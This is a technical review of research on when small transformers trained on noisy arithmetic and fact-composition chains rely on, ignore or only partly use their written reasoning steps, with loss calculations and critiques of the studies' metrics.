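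In the four-phase run, both contrasts rose sharply and later declined, matching the changes in entropy. So the network distinguished most strongly between consistent and conflicting chains when its answers were least certain.

### Self-verification, or noticing a mismatch

Wang and colleagues interpret these results as implicit self-verification. They think the mixed model checks the question against the step and expresses the outcome as uncertainty, and they see this as an early form of the self-checking that large reasoning models display. A simpler reading is that the model detects a mismatch and its output becomes less certain.

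Both readings require the model to compare the question with the step, and its answers are good evidence that it does. A model that is confident after `2×9−19 → 18−19 →` and unsure after `2×9−19 → 55−19 →` must be using both the question and the step. The comparison also takes some arithmetic, since nothing about the number 55 itself shows that it is wrong.

Some much larger models check arithmetic in a simpler way. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examines how four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters judge worked solutions to simple sums. It identifies attention heads, called consistency heads, that check whether the digits in one part of a solution match the digits in another. The digits match even in a wrong solution if it repeats its error, for example by stating that 5+8=16 and concluding that Jane had 16 apples. One of the models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B,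 classified only about 12% of such cases correctly. All four models could compute the sum without error, but the correct result formed in the higher layers, after the middle layers had compared the digits.

The hidden-state contrast is weaker evidence for self-verification than it may seem. A network calculates its answer probabilities from its final hidden state, so that state has to differ between a chain that leaves the model confident and one that leaves it unsure. The contrast should therefore rise and fall with the gap in confidence, and it did. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes one way this can work in larger models, where certain neurons in the final layer raise or lower the model's confidence with hardly any effect on which token it predicts. It is unknown whether the small arithmetic models contain such neurons, but a score based on the single largest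 value in the final layer's output could not distinguish a general confidence signal from a record of the comparison itself.

The attention contrast is somewhat better evidence, because the network computes attention scores before it produces a prediction. But any two chains with different numbers will produce somewhat different scores, and a difference between two tables of scores does not show that the answer depends on that difference.

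Switching off parts of the network would be more informative. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this with a 3-billion-parameter model they had trained by reinforcement learning to combine given numbers into a target number. After each attempt, the model writes either "this works" or "not" followed by the number it reached. Out of 576 attention heads, they found 33 that attended strongly to the target in the prompt when the model reached a correct solution. Disabling as few as three of these heads stopped the model from recognising correct solutions. Bertolazzi and colleagues instead replaced the activity of six consistency heads with activity recorded on an error that the model they studied could detect, and this was enough to change its verdicts.

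The equivalent test for the arithmetic model would disable, during the mixed phase, the heads that carry information from the question to the answer position. If the model then went back to answering 36 with confidence, the check would be a separate mechanism in addition to stepwise reasoning. Wang and colleagues measured the contrasts but did not try to remove whatever mechanism produces them.

Fuller verification also includes acting on the error. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, built this into transformers with 1 to 16 million parameters that solved multiplication and Sudoku. Each model writes a step and then labels it right or wrong. If it labels the step wrong, it discards the step and tries again. They proved that, in a simplified version of this procedure with unlimited attempts, retrying improves accuracy as long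 as the rate of accepting bad steps and the rate of rejecting good ones add up to less than 1. The checker only has to be better than chance, so even a weak mismatch detector would help a model that could act on it.

The mixed model has no such opportunity, because the token after the second arrow has to be the answer. It also does not use the mismatch to choose the better source, although the question was the intact one in about nine in ten conflicts in the four-phase run. With further training in this run, the model learned to favour the question rather than build on its check for mismatches, and the contrast between consistent and conflicting chains shrank again.

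"Mismatch detection" is the more accurate name for what the small model has been shown to do, but the more ambitious reading has some support. Lee and colleagues found similar verification components in their model before any reinforcement learning, so next-token prediction can evidently produce parts of a self-checking mechanism. A mismatch detector could be one of those parts.

### Other seeds, depths and moduli

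Wang and colleagues generated three training sets with the same noise levels but different random seeds. The transitions came at substantially different times, so the update counts from any single run are not constants. At some noise levels, even the final phase differed. Two developers who followed the same recipe could therefore end up with one model that uses its steps and another that ignores them. With only three seeds, it is hard to know how often each outcome occurs.

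A model with five layers instead of three, trained with the same noise as in the four-phase run, passed through the phases faster. It still ended in skip-step reasoning, but the entropy no longer had a bump. The interventional non-flip rate, the share of answers that stay the same when the step is edited, dropped sharply and was back at 1 between 5,000 and 10,000 updates. The model therefore relied on its steps only briefly, and widely spaced checkpoints could miss this period.

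Wang and colleagues then gave the five-layer model a harder task by raising the modulus from 97 to 113, which increases the number of possible products by about a third. The entropy again showed four phases, the non-flip rate tracked the shift from stepwise to mixed to skip-step reasoning, and the hidden-state contrast developed as before. This suggests that how visible the phases are depends on how hard the task is for the model, not just on the model's size.

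Three-layer models behaved much the same with a modulus of 83. Accuracy reached 90%, stayed level through the mixed phase and then rose to around 99%. The non-flip rate fell to zero during stepwise reasoning and later climbed towards one. Adding parentheses that don't change the calculation, as in (2×9)−19, made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues conclude from these variations that the pattern is robust and would persist at larger scales. The variations show that the pattern is not specific to the number 97 or to three layers. But the variations are small, and all the models are tiny compared with current language models.

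### How far the result reaches

The chains contain a single written step, and three layers are enough to solve the problem without it. A skip-step phase might never occur on a problem that needs twenty dependent steps. The errors are also artificial and occur at random, whereas mistakes in human solutions or in text written by other models tend to cluster in the harder places, where a model would also struggle to work out the answer itself.

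The model was trained only by next-token prediction on fixed examples. It was never rewarded for answers it reached through its own steps, so the experiment cannot show how reinforcement learning would affect any of the phases.

The order of the phases does not hold in general either. Pengmei and colleagues found the opposite order in their small transformers, which produced correct answers before correct steps. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a companion study from Zhong's group, found that small transformers often learned the parts of arithmetic tasks in parallel, or in the reverse of the order that the standard written procedure suggests, for example learning the higher-place digits before the lower ones.

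*Beyond Semantics* (2025) confirms that models trained from scratch can do without meaningful steps. Transformers trained on reasoning traces unrelated to their problems performed about as well as models trained on correct traces, and better on problems unlike those in training. This resembles the arithmetic task with reasoning noise of 1, where the step carries no information about the answer. But these results compare models after training, so they do not show whether reliance on the steps rose and fell during training.

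*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) is the closest later study to follow models through training. Most of its models reason in hidden states that they feed back into themselves instead of writing steps as text, so it is not a replication. The researchers used GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and a Llama model with about 1 billion. In each problem, the model must decide which of two candidates can be reached through a network of stated connections. The researchers changed one connection so that the other candidate became correct, and counted how often a model that had answered the original problem correctly switched its answer.

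The training method COCONUT starts with written steps and replaces them with hidden states one at a time. Over ten epochs of this training, GPT-2's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the rate at which it followed the edits fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. This rate also fell with two more training seeds and in the Llama model. Late in training, GPT-2 answered 97% of problems correctly when an edit left the answer unchanged but only 21% when the edit reversed it, so it was not generally confused by edited problems. With CODI, a method that uses hidden states from the start, the model hardly ever followed the edits at any stage.

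As in the arithmetic run, accuracy improved while the model lost a connection it had earlier, but the connection was a different one. Jin and colleagues edited the question, and a model that skips steps, like the arithmetic one, would easily pass that test because it computes its answers from the question. In a second experiment, which is closer to editing a written step, they replaced all the hidden reasoning states with random noise and checked whether the answer changed. On the network problems, GPT-2's answers became less sensitive to this replacement as training went on.

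They then repeated the test on school mathematics problems in two formats, training a separate COCONUT model for each. Sensitivity to the noise fell during training in the model that chose between two answers, but rose and stayed high to the end in the model that had to produce the number itself.

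## Why the model leaves stepwise reasoning: noise, simplicity and loss

In the four-phase arithmetic run, the model first computed its answers from the written step and later ignored the step. Two tendencies of training explain most of this change. Training pushes the model towards the rule that predicts the answers best, and in that run the question predicted them more reliably than the step did. Training also tends to find simple rules before more complex ones, even when the complex ones fit better, which researchers call simplicity bias. Computing 18−19 from the step takes one operation, while computing 2×9−19 from the question takes two, so the model learns to use the step first. It switches to the question only if the question predicts the answer sufficiently better than the step does.

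### What each rule costs

The noise levels determine the lowest average loss each rule can reach. The figures that follow are calculations from those levels, not measurements by Wang and colleagues. They are in nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and assume that a corrupt question or step points to a random number from 0 to 96.

In the four-phase run, prompt noise was 0.01 and reasoning noise was 0.1. The step led to the correct answer in 90.1% of chains, where the extra 0.1% comes from corrupt steps that gave the right number by luck. An ideal stepwise model therefore gives the step's answer a probability of 0.901 and divides the rest among the other 96 numbers, which get about 0.001 each. Its loss is 0.104 when the step is right and 6.88 when the step is wrong, so on average

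stepwise loss = 0.901 × 0.104 + 0.099 × 6.88 ≈ 0.77

The question led to the correct answer in 99.0% of chains. The same calculation gives

skip-step loss = 0.990 × 0.010 + 0.0099 × 9.18 ≈ 0.10

The question and the step pointed to different answers in 10.8% of chains. On these, an ideal mixed model spreads its probability evenly over all 97 numbers, which costs ln 97, or 4.57. On the other chains its loss is almost zero, so

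mixed loss = 0.108 × 4.57 ≈ 0.49

The best possible model would use both sources and weigh them by their reliability. When they conflicted, it would give about 91% of its probability to the question's answer, 8% to the step's answer and 1% to all the other numbers together. Its average loss would be about 0.04. The table also shows the same calculations for the run in which both noise levels were 0.1.

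| Rule | Accuracy, noise 0.01 and 0.1 | Loss, noise 0.01 and 0.1 | Accuracy, both 0.1 | Loss, both 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 90% | 0.77 | 90% | 0.77 |
| Mixed, with an even spread | 89% | 0.49 | 81% | 0.86 |
| Skip-step | 99% | 0.10 | 90% | 0.77 |
| Best possible | 99% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.21 |

In the four-phase run, each new phase has a lower loss than the one before. The losses also show why accuracy stalled midway through the run. About 0.68 of the stepwise model's loss of 0.77 comes from chains with a corrupt step, where it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.001. The mixed model raises that probability to about 0.01, which reduces the loss on such a chain from 6.88 to 4.57, but it still almost never picks the correct answer.

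Loss alone cannot explain why the model went through the earlier phases, since the skip-step rule would have given a lower loss than the other two rules from the start. The explanation also relies on simplicity bias to account for why the model found the skip-step rule last.

The last phase may not have been pure skip-step reasoning either. Wang and colleagues found that the final model's predictions were very close to the best possible ones, and the best possible model still gives the step's answer 8% probability in a conflict. The interventional non-flip rate would not detect this because the top answer stays the same after an edit. A pure skip-step model would be only 0.06 nats from the optimum, which could easily look like zero on a graph, so the results fit either a model that ignored the step or one that used it slightly.

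If the arithmetic model passes through the idealised rules, its loss on the answer should level off near the predicted values of 0.77 and 0.49 before it reaches 0.10. To test this, an experimenter would have to record the answer loss separately, because the usual training loss also includes the tokens of the written step. Similar plateaus appear in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), where small transformers learned to continue random sequences and their training loss levelled off near the losses of particular simple predictors.

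### Equal noise does not favour an even spread

Wang and colleagues claim that the loss kept their equal-noise model in the mixed phase. This holds only for the best combination of question and step, which has a loss of 0.21. The even spread they use to define mixed reasoning has a loss of 0.86, worse than relying on either source alone.

The model's spread may not have been quite even, which would reconcile this with the result. An even spread gives each candidate answer about 1.0%. Raising that to 1.7% would bring the loss just below 0.77. The model's probabilities would still look nearly flat, but its most probable answer would be one of the two candidates, so its accuracy would be about 90%, compared with 81% for an even spread.

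The phase labels cannot settle the matter, partly because of how Wang and colleagues measured distance. Their stepwise and skip-step reference patterns each give every answer but one a probability of 0. A network always gives the other answers some probability, so the KL formula, taken literally, divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. The finite distances they plot therefore require some adjustment, such as replacing each zero with a tiny positive number.

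The size of that number can change the label. A model that splits its probability equally between the two candidates whenever they conflict has a distance of ln(97/2), or 3.88, from the even spread. If the experimenter replaces the zeros with one in a million, the model's average distance from the stepwise pattern is about 1.2, and it counts as stepwise (or equally as skip-step). If the replacement is 10⁻²⁰, that distance grows to about 4.2, and the same model counts as mixed. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the code for this value, and would do better to record the two candidates' probabilities directly.

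Another complication is that the experimenters tested each model on steps it had written, and a model trained on noisy chains learns to write noisy steps. With both noise levels at 0.1, a model that had learned the data perfectly would write a step that disagreed with the question about 19% of the time, even when the question was intact. Corrupt questions and corrupt steps both contribute to this, because each teaches the model that a step often doesn't match the question above it.

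Wang and colleagues found that the share of fully consistent chains fell as reasoning noise rose, and they interpret this as a declining ability to reason. Some of that decline would occur even in a model with perfect arithmetic, because the model samples its steps from the probabilities it learned. They correct for this in one of their inconsistency ratios, RIR₂, by dividing by the share of chains with a wrong step. A pure skip-step model then scores about 1 however noisy its steps are, because a wrong step doesn't make its answer less likely to be right.

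### How much noise the model tolerates

If only loss mattered, a model would stop reasoning step by step as soon as reasoning noise exceeded prompt noise. Wang and colleagues tested when models actually stop by training them with prompt noise of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, each combined with a range of reasoning noise levels. At every level of prompt noise, both unfaithfulness scores stayed low until reasoning noise passed a threshold, then rose sharply. The same happened with a modulus of 83. One set of measurements used only reasoning noise levels of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so those results show only which two neighbouring values each threshold lies between.

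In *emergent reasoning*, a blog post about these experiments, Zhong (2026) adds that models kept using their steps even when reasoning noise was slightly higher than prompt noise. Switching from the steps to the question would gain little in such cases. With prompt noise of 0.1 and reasoning noise of 0.12, for example, it would reduce the ideal loss from 0.91 to 0.77. That saves 0.13 nats per answer, compared with 0.67 in the four-phase run.

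On clean data, both rules have an ideal loss of zero, so neither has an advantage in loss. Models trained on clean chains still relied on the intermediate step almost completely, with unfaithfulness scores close to zero. This is the clearest sign that something besides loss determines which rule a model learns.

Wang and colleagues write in their main text that higher prompt noise generally pushes the model towards skip-step reasoning, but in their appendix they attribute this effect to higher reasoning noise. The appendix must be right, because prompt noise makes the question less reliable and so less useful to the model, and their measurements show that models favour stepwise reasoning as prompt noise rises. The sentence in the main text is probably a slip, since it describes an experiment that varied only reasoning noise and held prompt noise at 0.1.

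In that experiment, reasoning noise ranged from 0.001 to 0.9, and the models were labelled throughout training. As the noise increased, the number of phases in a run rose from two to three and then four. At the higher noise levels, longer training also moved models further towards skipping steps. The thresholds therefore depend on when training stops, and a model that still uses its steps after 62,500 updates might stop using them later.

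Zhong proposes that reasoning examples with little noise may turn a model that only matches patterns into one that reasons causally, and notes that he has not tested this beyond synthetic data. In these experiments, the reliability of the prompt relative to the reasoning steps mattered as well as the amount of noise. A model with prompt noise of 0.1 and reasoning noise of 0.01 kept using its steps even though a tenth of its questions were corrupt. Collections of worked solutions probably have more noise in the reasoning than in the questions, because questions tend to be short and carefully checked, while a long solution has many places for an error. If so, the noise in ordinary training data would tend to favour skipping the steps, at least on problems easy enough to solve without them.

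### Testing the simplicity explanation

Wang and colleagues tested simplicity bias by making the question harder. They replaced a×b−c with (a+b)×c−d, so the question contained three operations while the written step still contained one, as in (2+3)×4−7 → 20−7 → 13. They also reduced the modulus to 29. With prompt noise fixed at 0.01, models trained on the harder questions tolerated more reasoning noise before they switched to skipping.

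Simplicity bias predicts this, since the skip-step rule became harder and the stepwise rule did not. The size of the effect is harder to interpret if the two-operation models in the comparison used the original modulus of 97. A smaller modulus leaves fewer wrong answers to spread probability over, which reduces the gain from switching. At noise levels of 0.01 and 0.1, the gain falls from 0.67 nats to 0.55. A smaller modulus also makes the arithmetic easier to learn, which could have the opposite effect. Comparing two and three operations at the same modulus would avoid both problems.

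When Wang and colleagues swapped the question and the step, their model computed the answer from 18−19 even when 2×9−19 was closer to the answer. This rules out the explanation that a model simply uses the expression nearest the answer. The test used only clean data, so it shows which expression a model uses when both are perfectly reliable, but not how strong that tendency is when their reliability differs.

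Neither experiment separates simplicity from frequency. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, reviews evidence that networks learn simple statistics before complicated ones. Early in training, for instance, a language model's predictions reflect the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, then of triples. But the paper cautions that networks might actually favour frequent patterns, since simple patterns are often common.

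That concern applies to the arithmetic task. The written step has 9,409 possible pairs of numbers, and the question has 912,673 possible triples. In 2,000,000 examples, each pair appears about 213 times on average and each triple only about twice. The three-operation version increases this imbalance, because a given pair in the step recurs 841 times as often as a given set of four numbers in the question. Swapping the order of the expressions does not change these frequencies. An experimenter could make some questions recur as often as the steps, but the model might then memorise their answers.

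Alternatively, the simpler rule may win only because the model learns it sooner. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) describes a network in which separate sub-circuits memorise and generalise. How fast one learns depends on how much of the loss the other has already removed. In the arithmetic model, a step rule that already predicts every clean chain correctly would leave almost no error from which the question rule could develop. Corrupt steps would leave such an error. This explanation does not require the model to have a lasting preference for simple rules.

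### Theories of when a network switches rules

Two recent theories describe the trade-off between loss and simplicity mathematically, and both have passed tests on other tasks. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression. A network behaves as though it were looking for the shortest total description of its training data, where

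total cost = cost of describing the rule + number of examples × average loss per example

A rule's complexity adds a fixed penalty, while the penalty for its errors grows with the number of examples. A simple rule can therefore have a lower total penalty than a more complex rule with fewer errors on a small dataset, but a higher one on a large dataset.

Suppose, for illustration, that the skip-step rule takes 100,000 nats more to describe than the stepwise rule. With the noise of the four-phase run, it saves 0.67 nats per chain and makes up the difference after about 150,000 chains. With noise levels of 0.1 and 0.12, it saves 0.13 nats per chain and needs about 760,000 chains. On clean data it saves nothing, so it never makes up the difference.

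Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and its shape was a harder but better one. In other tests, a small pattern at the edge of the image was more predictive than the shape, but the network had to memorise many such patterns to use it. They trained networks on datasets of different sizes to find the size at which each network switched from one clue to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

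Two results from Marty and colleagues closely match the arithmetic experiments. Networks abandoned the simple clue sooner when it was noisier, just as higher reasoning noise encourages skipping. They also took longer to adopt the edge patterns when there were more of them to memorise, much as the three-operation questions delayed skipping. The theory's ideal learner switches abruptly, but real networks used both clues around the switching point. The mixed phase may be a similar overlap, although overlap alone would not explain why the model becomes uncertain when its sources disagree. Marty and colleagues varied the amount of data, whereas the four-phase run followed one network through training.

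Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) followed networks through training in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. In one task, each imaginary urn held a different mixture of coloured balls. The transformer received a series of balls from one urn and had to predict the next. It could generalise by counting the colours in the series, or it could memorise the training urns and work out which one the balls came from. Memorising takes a more complex rule but predicts the training data better. With an intermediate number of training urns, transformers first generalised and later memorised.

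Their theory compares the two strategies with the formula

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − C

where N is the number of training updates, ΔL is how much lower the loss of the complex strategy is, and C is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants γ and α describe how quickly evidence from the data accumulates. When η is negative the simple strategy dominates, and when it is positive the complex one does. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

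N* = [C ÷ (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

Wurgaft and colleagues estimated C from the compressed size of the code and data for each strategy, and fitted only three constants to the transformers' behaviour. On three kinds of task, the predicted balance between strategies correlated with the measured balance at 0.98 or higher.

If the same formula holds for the arithmetic model, with stepwise reasoning as the simple strategy and skip-step reasoning as the complex one, it explains why longer training encourages skipping only when skipping reduces the loss. On clean data ΔL is zero, so the switching time is infinite. If ΔL is slightly above zero, the model would eventually switch, but perhaps long after the experiment had ended. This delay would produce an apparent noise threshold that shifts as training continues. Fitting the formula to runs of different lengths and noise levels would test this, and the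 saved results of the existing experiments might be enough to start.

Wurgaft and colleagues also found that networks with wider internal layers behaved as though complexity were penalized less. This fits the five-layer arithmetic model's faster switch to skipping, though that model had more layers rather than wider ones.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers a theory of how a network's weights change during training, which neither formula describes. In this theory, training moves the network from near one saddle point to near the next, and the solutions it finds need more and more hidden units or attention heads. Training is slow near a saddle point, which would explain long plateaus with sudden changes between them. The theory would also fit the suggestion by Wang and colleagues that their equal-noise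 model was stuck near such a point. Applying it here would require showing that the stepwise rule uses fewer heads or units than the skip-step rule, and counting arithmetic operations does not show this.

Simplicity bias can also keep a network using a wrong rule. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, trained transformers to compute functions of strings of zeros and ones. They randomly flipped some input bits but left the answers correct, much as Wang and colleagues corrupted questions and steps. The transformers learned some functions well, such as whether most of a few chosen bits were ones. But with randomly chosen functions, they often reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs without learning the function that applied to clean ones.

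Peters and colleagues explain this by noting that the best rule for noisy inputs is usually no more complex than the true function, and often simpler. They also designed an incorrect rule that was about as accurate on noisy data as the correct one, and transformers learned the incorrect rule. In the arithmetic task, the same bias towards simplicity favours the written step because the step is an easier source than the question. The bias would favour the question if the question were easier.

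### Questions that give the answer away

Wang and colleagues looked for this effect in an experiment on shortcuts. They used chains of the form (a±b)×c → d×c → answer, such as (7−3)×5 → 4×5 → 20, and changed the modulus to 38. They counted multipliers of 0, 2 and 19 as shortcuts. They reasoned that the answer is then very likely to be 0, so the model need not work out the step.

The three multipliers are very different. Multiplying by 0 always gives 0. Multiplying by 19 gives 0 if the other number is even and 19 if it is odd, so the model only has to compute whether a and b are both even or both odd. Multiplying by 2 can give any of 19 even numbers.

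| Multiplier | Possible answers | Chance that the answer is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 19 | 2 | 50% |
| 2, or any other even number except 0 | 19 | 5.3% |
| Any odd number except 19 | 38 | 2.6% |

Knowing that the multiplier is 2 therefore helps a model guess the answer no more than knowing that it is 4 or 36, although doubling may be easy to learn. If the three supposed shortcuts are equally common, a model that always guesses 0 would be right on about 52% of the shortcut questions, compared with 7.7% of all questions.

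With prompt noise of 0.01 and reasoning noise of 0.1, Wang and colleagues report more skipping on the shortcut questions throughout training. As evidence, they write that the non-flip rate was lower on these questions, but "lower" is almost certainly a mistake for "higher". By their definition, skipping produces a high non-flip rate, because a model that ignores its reasoning step keeps its answer when the step is edited. In their caption, they also describe the rate as becoming large early, and their other scores point towards skipping on these questions too.

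Even a higher non-flip rate would be weak evidence here. Suppose the experimenters edit only the first number in the step, as in the other experiments. A perfect stepwise model answers 0 whether it reads the original 4×0 or an edited 9×0. With a multiplier of 19, a random edit leaves its answer unchanged half the time. The model's non-flip rate would be about 52% on the shortcut questions and 7.7% on all questions, even though it relied on the written step every time. The consistency score RIR₁ has the same problem, because a stepwise model that writes the wrong first number still gets the right answer when the multiplier is 0.

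Wang and colleagues compare the shortcuts they study to cues such as a professor's opinion in the prompt. The comparison is loose, because a professor can be wrong, but a multiplier of 0 gives the correct answer whether the model takes it from the question or from the step. Editing the multiplier in the step would show which source the model used. If the question is (7−3)×0 and an experimenter changes the step from 4×0 to 4×5, a stepwise model should answer 20 and a model using the shortcut should still answer 0.

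## When correct answers come before correct steps

In the four-phase arithmetic run, the model relied on its written steps early in training but not later. Pengmei and colleagues report what looks like the reverse. For a period, their transformers gave correct answers after incorrect steps, and with further training the steps and answers agreed. But they measured consistency, not reliance, and in some of their tasks a model can use a wrong step and still get the right answer.

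### Familiar facts in new combinations

Pengmei and colleagues invented a knowledge base of 1,000 entities with attributes such as height. For one task they also invented relations that lead from one entity to another, as from a person to an employer. They trained transformers on every single fact, and on questions that combine several facts. In everyday terms, the four kinds of question look like this:

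| Task | Question | Written steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Who is tallest: Alice, Bob or Chloe? | 65, 72, 68 | Bob |
| Sorting | Put Alice, Bob and Chloe in order of height | Alice 65, Bob 72, Chloe 68 | Alice, Chloe, Bob |
| Composition | Where is Alice's employer based? | the employer | the city |
| Intersection | Who is 65 inches tall and 30 years old? | everyone of that height, everyone of that age | the one person on both lists |

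For each task, one 12-layer model learned to write the steps before the answer, and another with the same design learned to give only the answer. Training lasted up to 200,000 updates, and every step in the training data was correct. The training questions that required combining facts involved only 900 of the entities. The test questions involved the other 100, whose facts the models had learned individually but never had to combine.

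All the models answered questions about familiar entities perfectly. The table gives their accuracy on the held-back entities after training with 12.6 combined questions per single fact.

| Task | Facts to combine | Answers, with steps | Answers, without steps | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 3 | 96% | 91% | 95% |
| Sorting | 3 | 92% | 18% | 99% |
| Sorting | 4 | 83% | 4% | 98% |
| Composition | 2 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
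| Intersection | 2 | 1% | 0% | 93% |
| Intersection | 3 | 7% | 0% | 84% |

The sorting models that wrote no steps were probably guessing. Three entities have 6 possible orders and four have 24, so a model that listed the right entities in random order would score 17% with three and 4% with four. Writing down the heights therefore took the models from guessing to mostly correct sorting. It helped much less on the comparison task, because the model could learn to compare three entities without writing anything.

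Composition without steps failed completely, and other studies suggest why. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) found that a model could not use a fact as the second link in a chain unless it had seen the fact in that position during training. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) locates the weakness in the transformer's upper layers, which have to look up the second fact after the lower layers have found the first. A model that writes out the intermediate entity can start the second lookup from the bottom layer.

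Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, confirmed that models use the written entity in this way. They trained an eight-layer transformer on a similar composition task. It answered questions about held-back facts almost perfectly when it wrote out the steps, but without them it could not answer these questions even after millions of updates. They then replaced activations inside the network to find which ones affected the answer. Once the model had written the intermediate entity, it reasoned stepwise, computing the answer from that entity and the second relation and no longer using the first entity or the first relation.

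When Pengmei and colleagues had the model write the candidate lists in the intersection task and then answer immediately, the lists for held-back entities were 100% correct, but only 1% of the answers were. Adding a count of the entities on every list barely helped. Putting the count before the lists reduced the accuracy of the steps to 2% or 3%.

### A learning curve with three parameters

Accuracy on held-back entities stayed low for a long time, rose quickly and then levelled off. Pengmei and colleagues fitted this rise with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, using the logarithm of the number of updates t:

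accuracy(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀)))

L is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, t₀ is the take-off point, where accuracy reaches half the ceiling, and s is the steepness of the rise. For sorting three entities with the most training data, the ceiling was 0.906, the take-off point was 55,000 updates and the steepness was 6.45. With these values, the curve gives an accuracy of 11% at 27,500 updates, 45% at 55,000 and 79% at 110,000.

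Take-off came later for longer lists and earlier when the training data contained more combined questions. These are the values for sorting with written steps:

| Combined questions per single fact | 3 entities | 4 entities | 5 entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 86,000 | 148,000 | 200,000 |
| 7.2 | 66,000 | 121,000 | 183,000 |
| 12.6 | 55,000 | 85,000 | 118,000 |

Writing out steps had a larger effect than either. When the task was to find the largest of three values and training data was most limited, the model that wrote steps began improving rapidly after about 16,000 updates, compared with about 120,000 for the model that did not.

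Some of the fitted values are extrapolations. A take-off of 200,000 updates falls at the end of training, when accuracy has reached only half the fitted ceiling of 74%. One comparison model without steps had a fitted ceiling of 105%. A low ceiling can also mean that a model learned only the format. In a version of the comparison task with five entities, some models without steps had ceilings of 15% to 18%, below the 20% expected from picking one of the five at random.

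Pengmei and colleagues explain the curves by analogy with chemistry. In an autocatalytic reaction, the product speeds up its own formation, and they suggest that a small piece of correct circuitry in the network speeds up the growth of the rest in the same way. They also borrow the Arrhenius equation, in which a reaction's rate depends on an energy barrier and the temperature. In their analogy, task difficulty corresponds to the barrier, the proportion of combined questions to the temperature, and written steps to a catalyst that replaces one high barrier with two lower ones.

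This is a useful description of the trends, but not evidence of a mechanism. Autocatalysis predicts a logistic curve in ordinary time. Pengmei and colleagues chose a curve in logarithmic time because it fitted, and they acknowledge that it does not follow from autocatalysis. They also did not measure a barrier or a temperature independently of the learning speeds that these are supposed to explain. Their equation adds the rates for learning the steps and learning the answer, as if either were enough, although a correct chain needs both.

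### A gap that opens and closes

In comparison and sorting, the unfaithfulness gap between answer accuracy and full-sequence accuracy started near zero, rose to a peak and then shrank. With more entities, the gap peaked higher and shrank later. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that the models found a shortcut to the answer before they learned to follow the steps.

The rise and fall of the gap is, by itself, weak evidence for a shortcut. The gap is zero both when the model gets everything wrong and when it gets everything right. If the model sometimes reaches the correct answer despite mistakes in its steps between those two points, the gap must rise and then fall.

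The size of the gap could still reveal a shortcut, but on comparison problems a model can make mistakes in its steps that don't change the answer. If it writes 65, 71, 68 instead of 65, 72, 68, the largest value still belongs to Bob. Suppose a model relies completely on its steps, always answering with the entity that has the largest written value. If one of three values is wrong and random, the answer is still right about two-thirds of the time. The table shows the gap this model would have, assuming independent errors and ignoring ties.

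| Chance that each written value is correct | Gap with 3 entities | Gap with 5 entities |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 points | 46 points |
| 80% | 30 points | 43 points |
| 95% | 9 points | 16 points |
| 100% | 0 points | 0 points |

As this model learns to recall the values, its gap shrinks to zero, and it shrinks later with five entities than with three. This resembles the pattern in the real models, even though this model uses no shortcut.

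The timing is also evidence against a shortcut. The gap opens while answer accuracy is rising, at around 16,000 updates in the three-entity comparison above. A model trained to answer directly took until about 120,000 updates. If the early correct answers came straight from the question, the model must have learned the direct method several times faster by training to write steps than it would have by training to answer directly. This is possible, since practice at recalling values might help with both, but a simpler explanation is that the model used its imperfect steps.

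The perfectly stepwise model cannot fully explain the results, however, because it never gives a wrong answer after correct steps. Pengmei and colleagues report that step accuracy rose faster than answer accuracy in both comparison and sorting, which they take as a sign that the models used shortcuts even when they knew the facts they needed. If both measures give credit only when everything is right, the faster rise also means that, for much of the time accuracy was improving, more chains had correct steps and a wrong answer than had wrong steps and a correct answer. On average, then, correct steps came before correct answers.

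In sorting, the researchers' scoring method inflates the unfaithfulness gap. It gives partial credit for each entity in the right position but requires whole chains to be completely correct. Suppose a model correctly writes the heights Alice 65, Bob 72, Chloe 68 and then answers Alice, Bob, Chloe. Only Alice is in the right place, so the answer gets one-third of a point and the whole chain gets none. This adds to the gap even though the steps are right and the answer is wrong. A model that always wrote the correct heights and then put the three entities in random order would have a gap of 17 points.

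Inconsistency can also persist to the end of training. *Beyond Semantics* describes transformers trained from scratch to write out a search through a maze and then a path to the goal. On held-out mazes of the usual difficulty, 88% of correct paths followed a valid search, but only 52% did on the hardest ones. A single illegal move among thousands of tokens made a search invalid, though as in the comparison task, such an error need not affect the answer.

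### What the activations leave unclear

Pengmei and colleagues also trained probes to predict the answer from the activations in each layer. The probes' accuracy was high in every layer of models with steps, whereas it rose gradually from the lower to the upper layers in comparison models without steps. The researchers attribute the high accuracy to the written values, which make the problem easier once they are part of the input.

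That explanation requires the probe to read the activations after the steps. The method description places it at the last token of the query, which would ordinarily come before the steps. If the probe was there, its success would mean that the model had worked out the answer before writing anything, which would support the shortcut explanation instead. Because the paper is ambiguous about the probe's position, the result could support either explanation.

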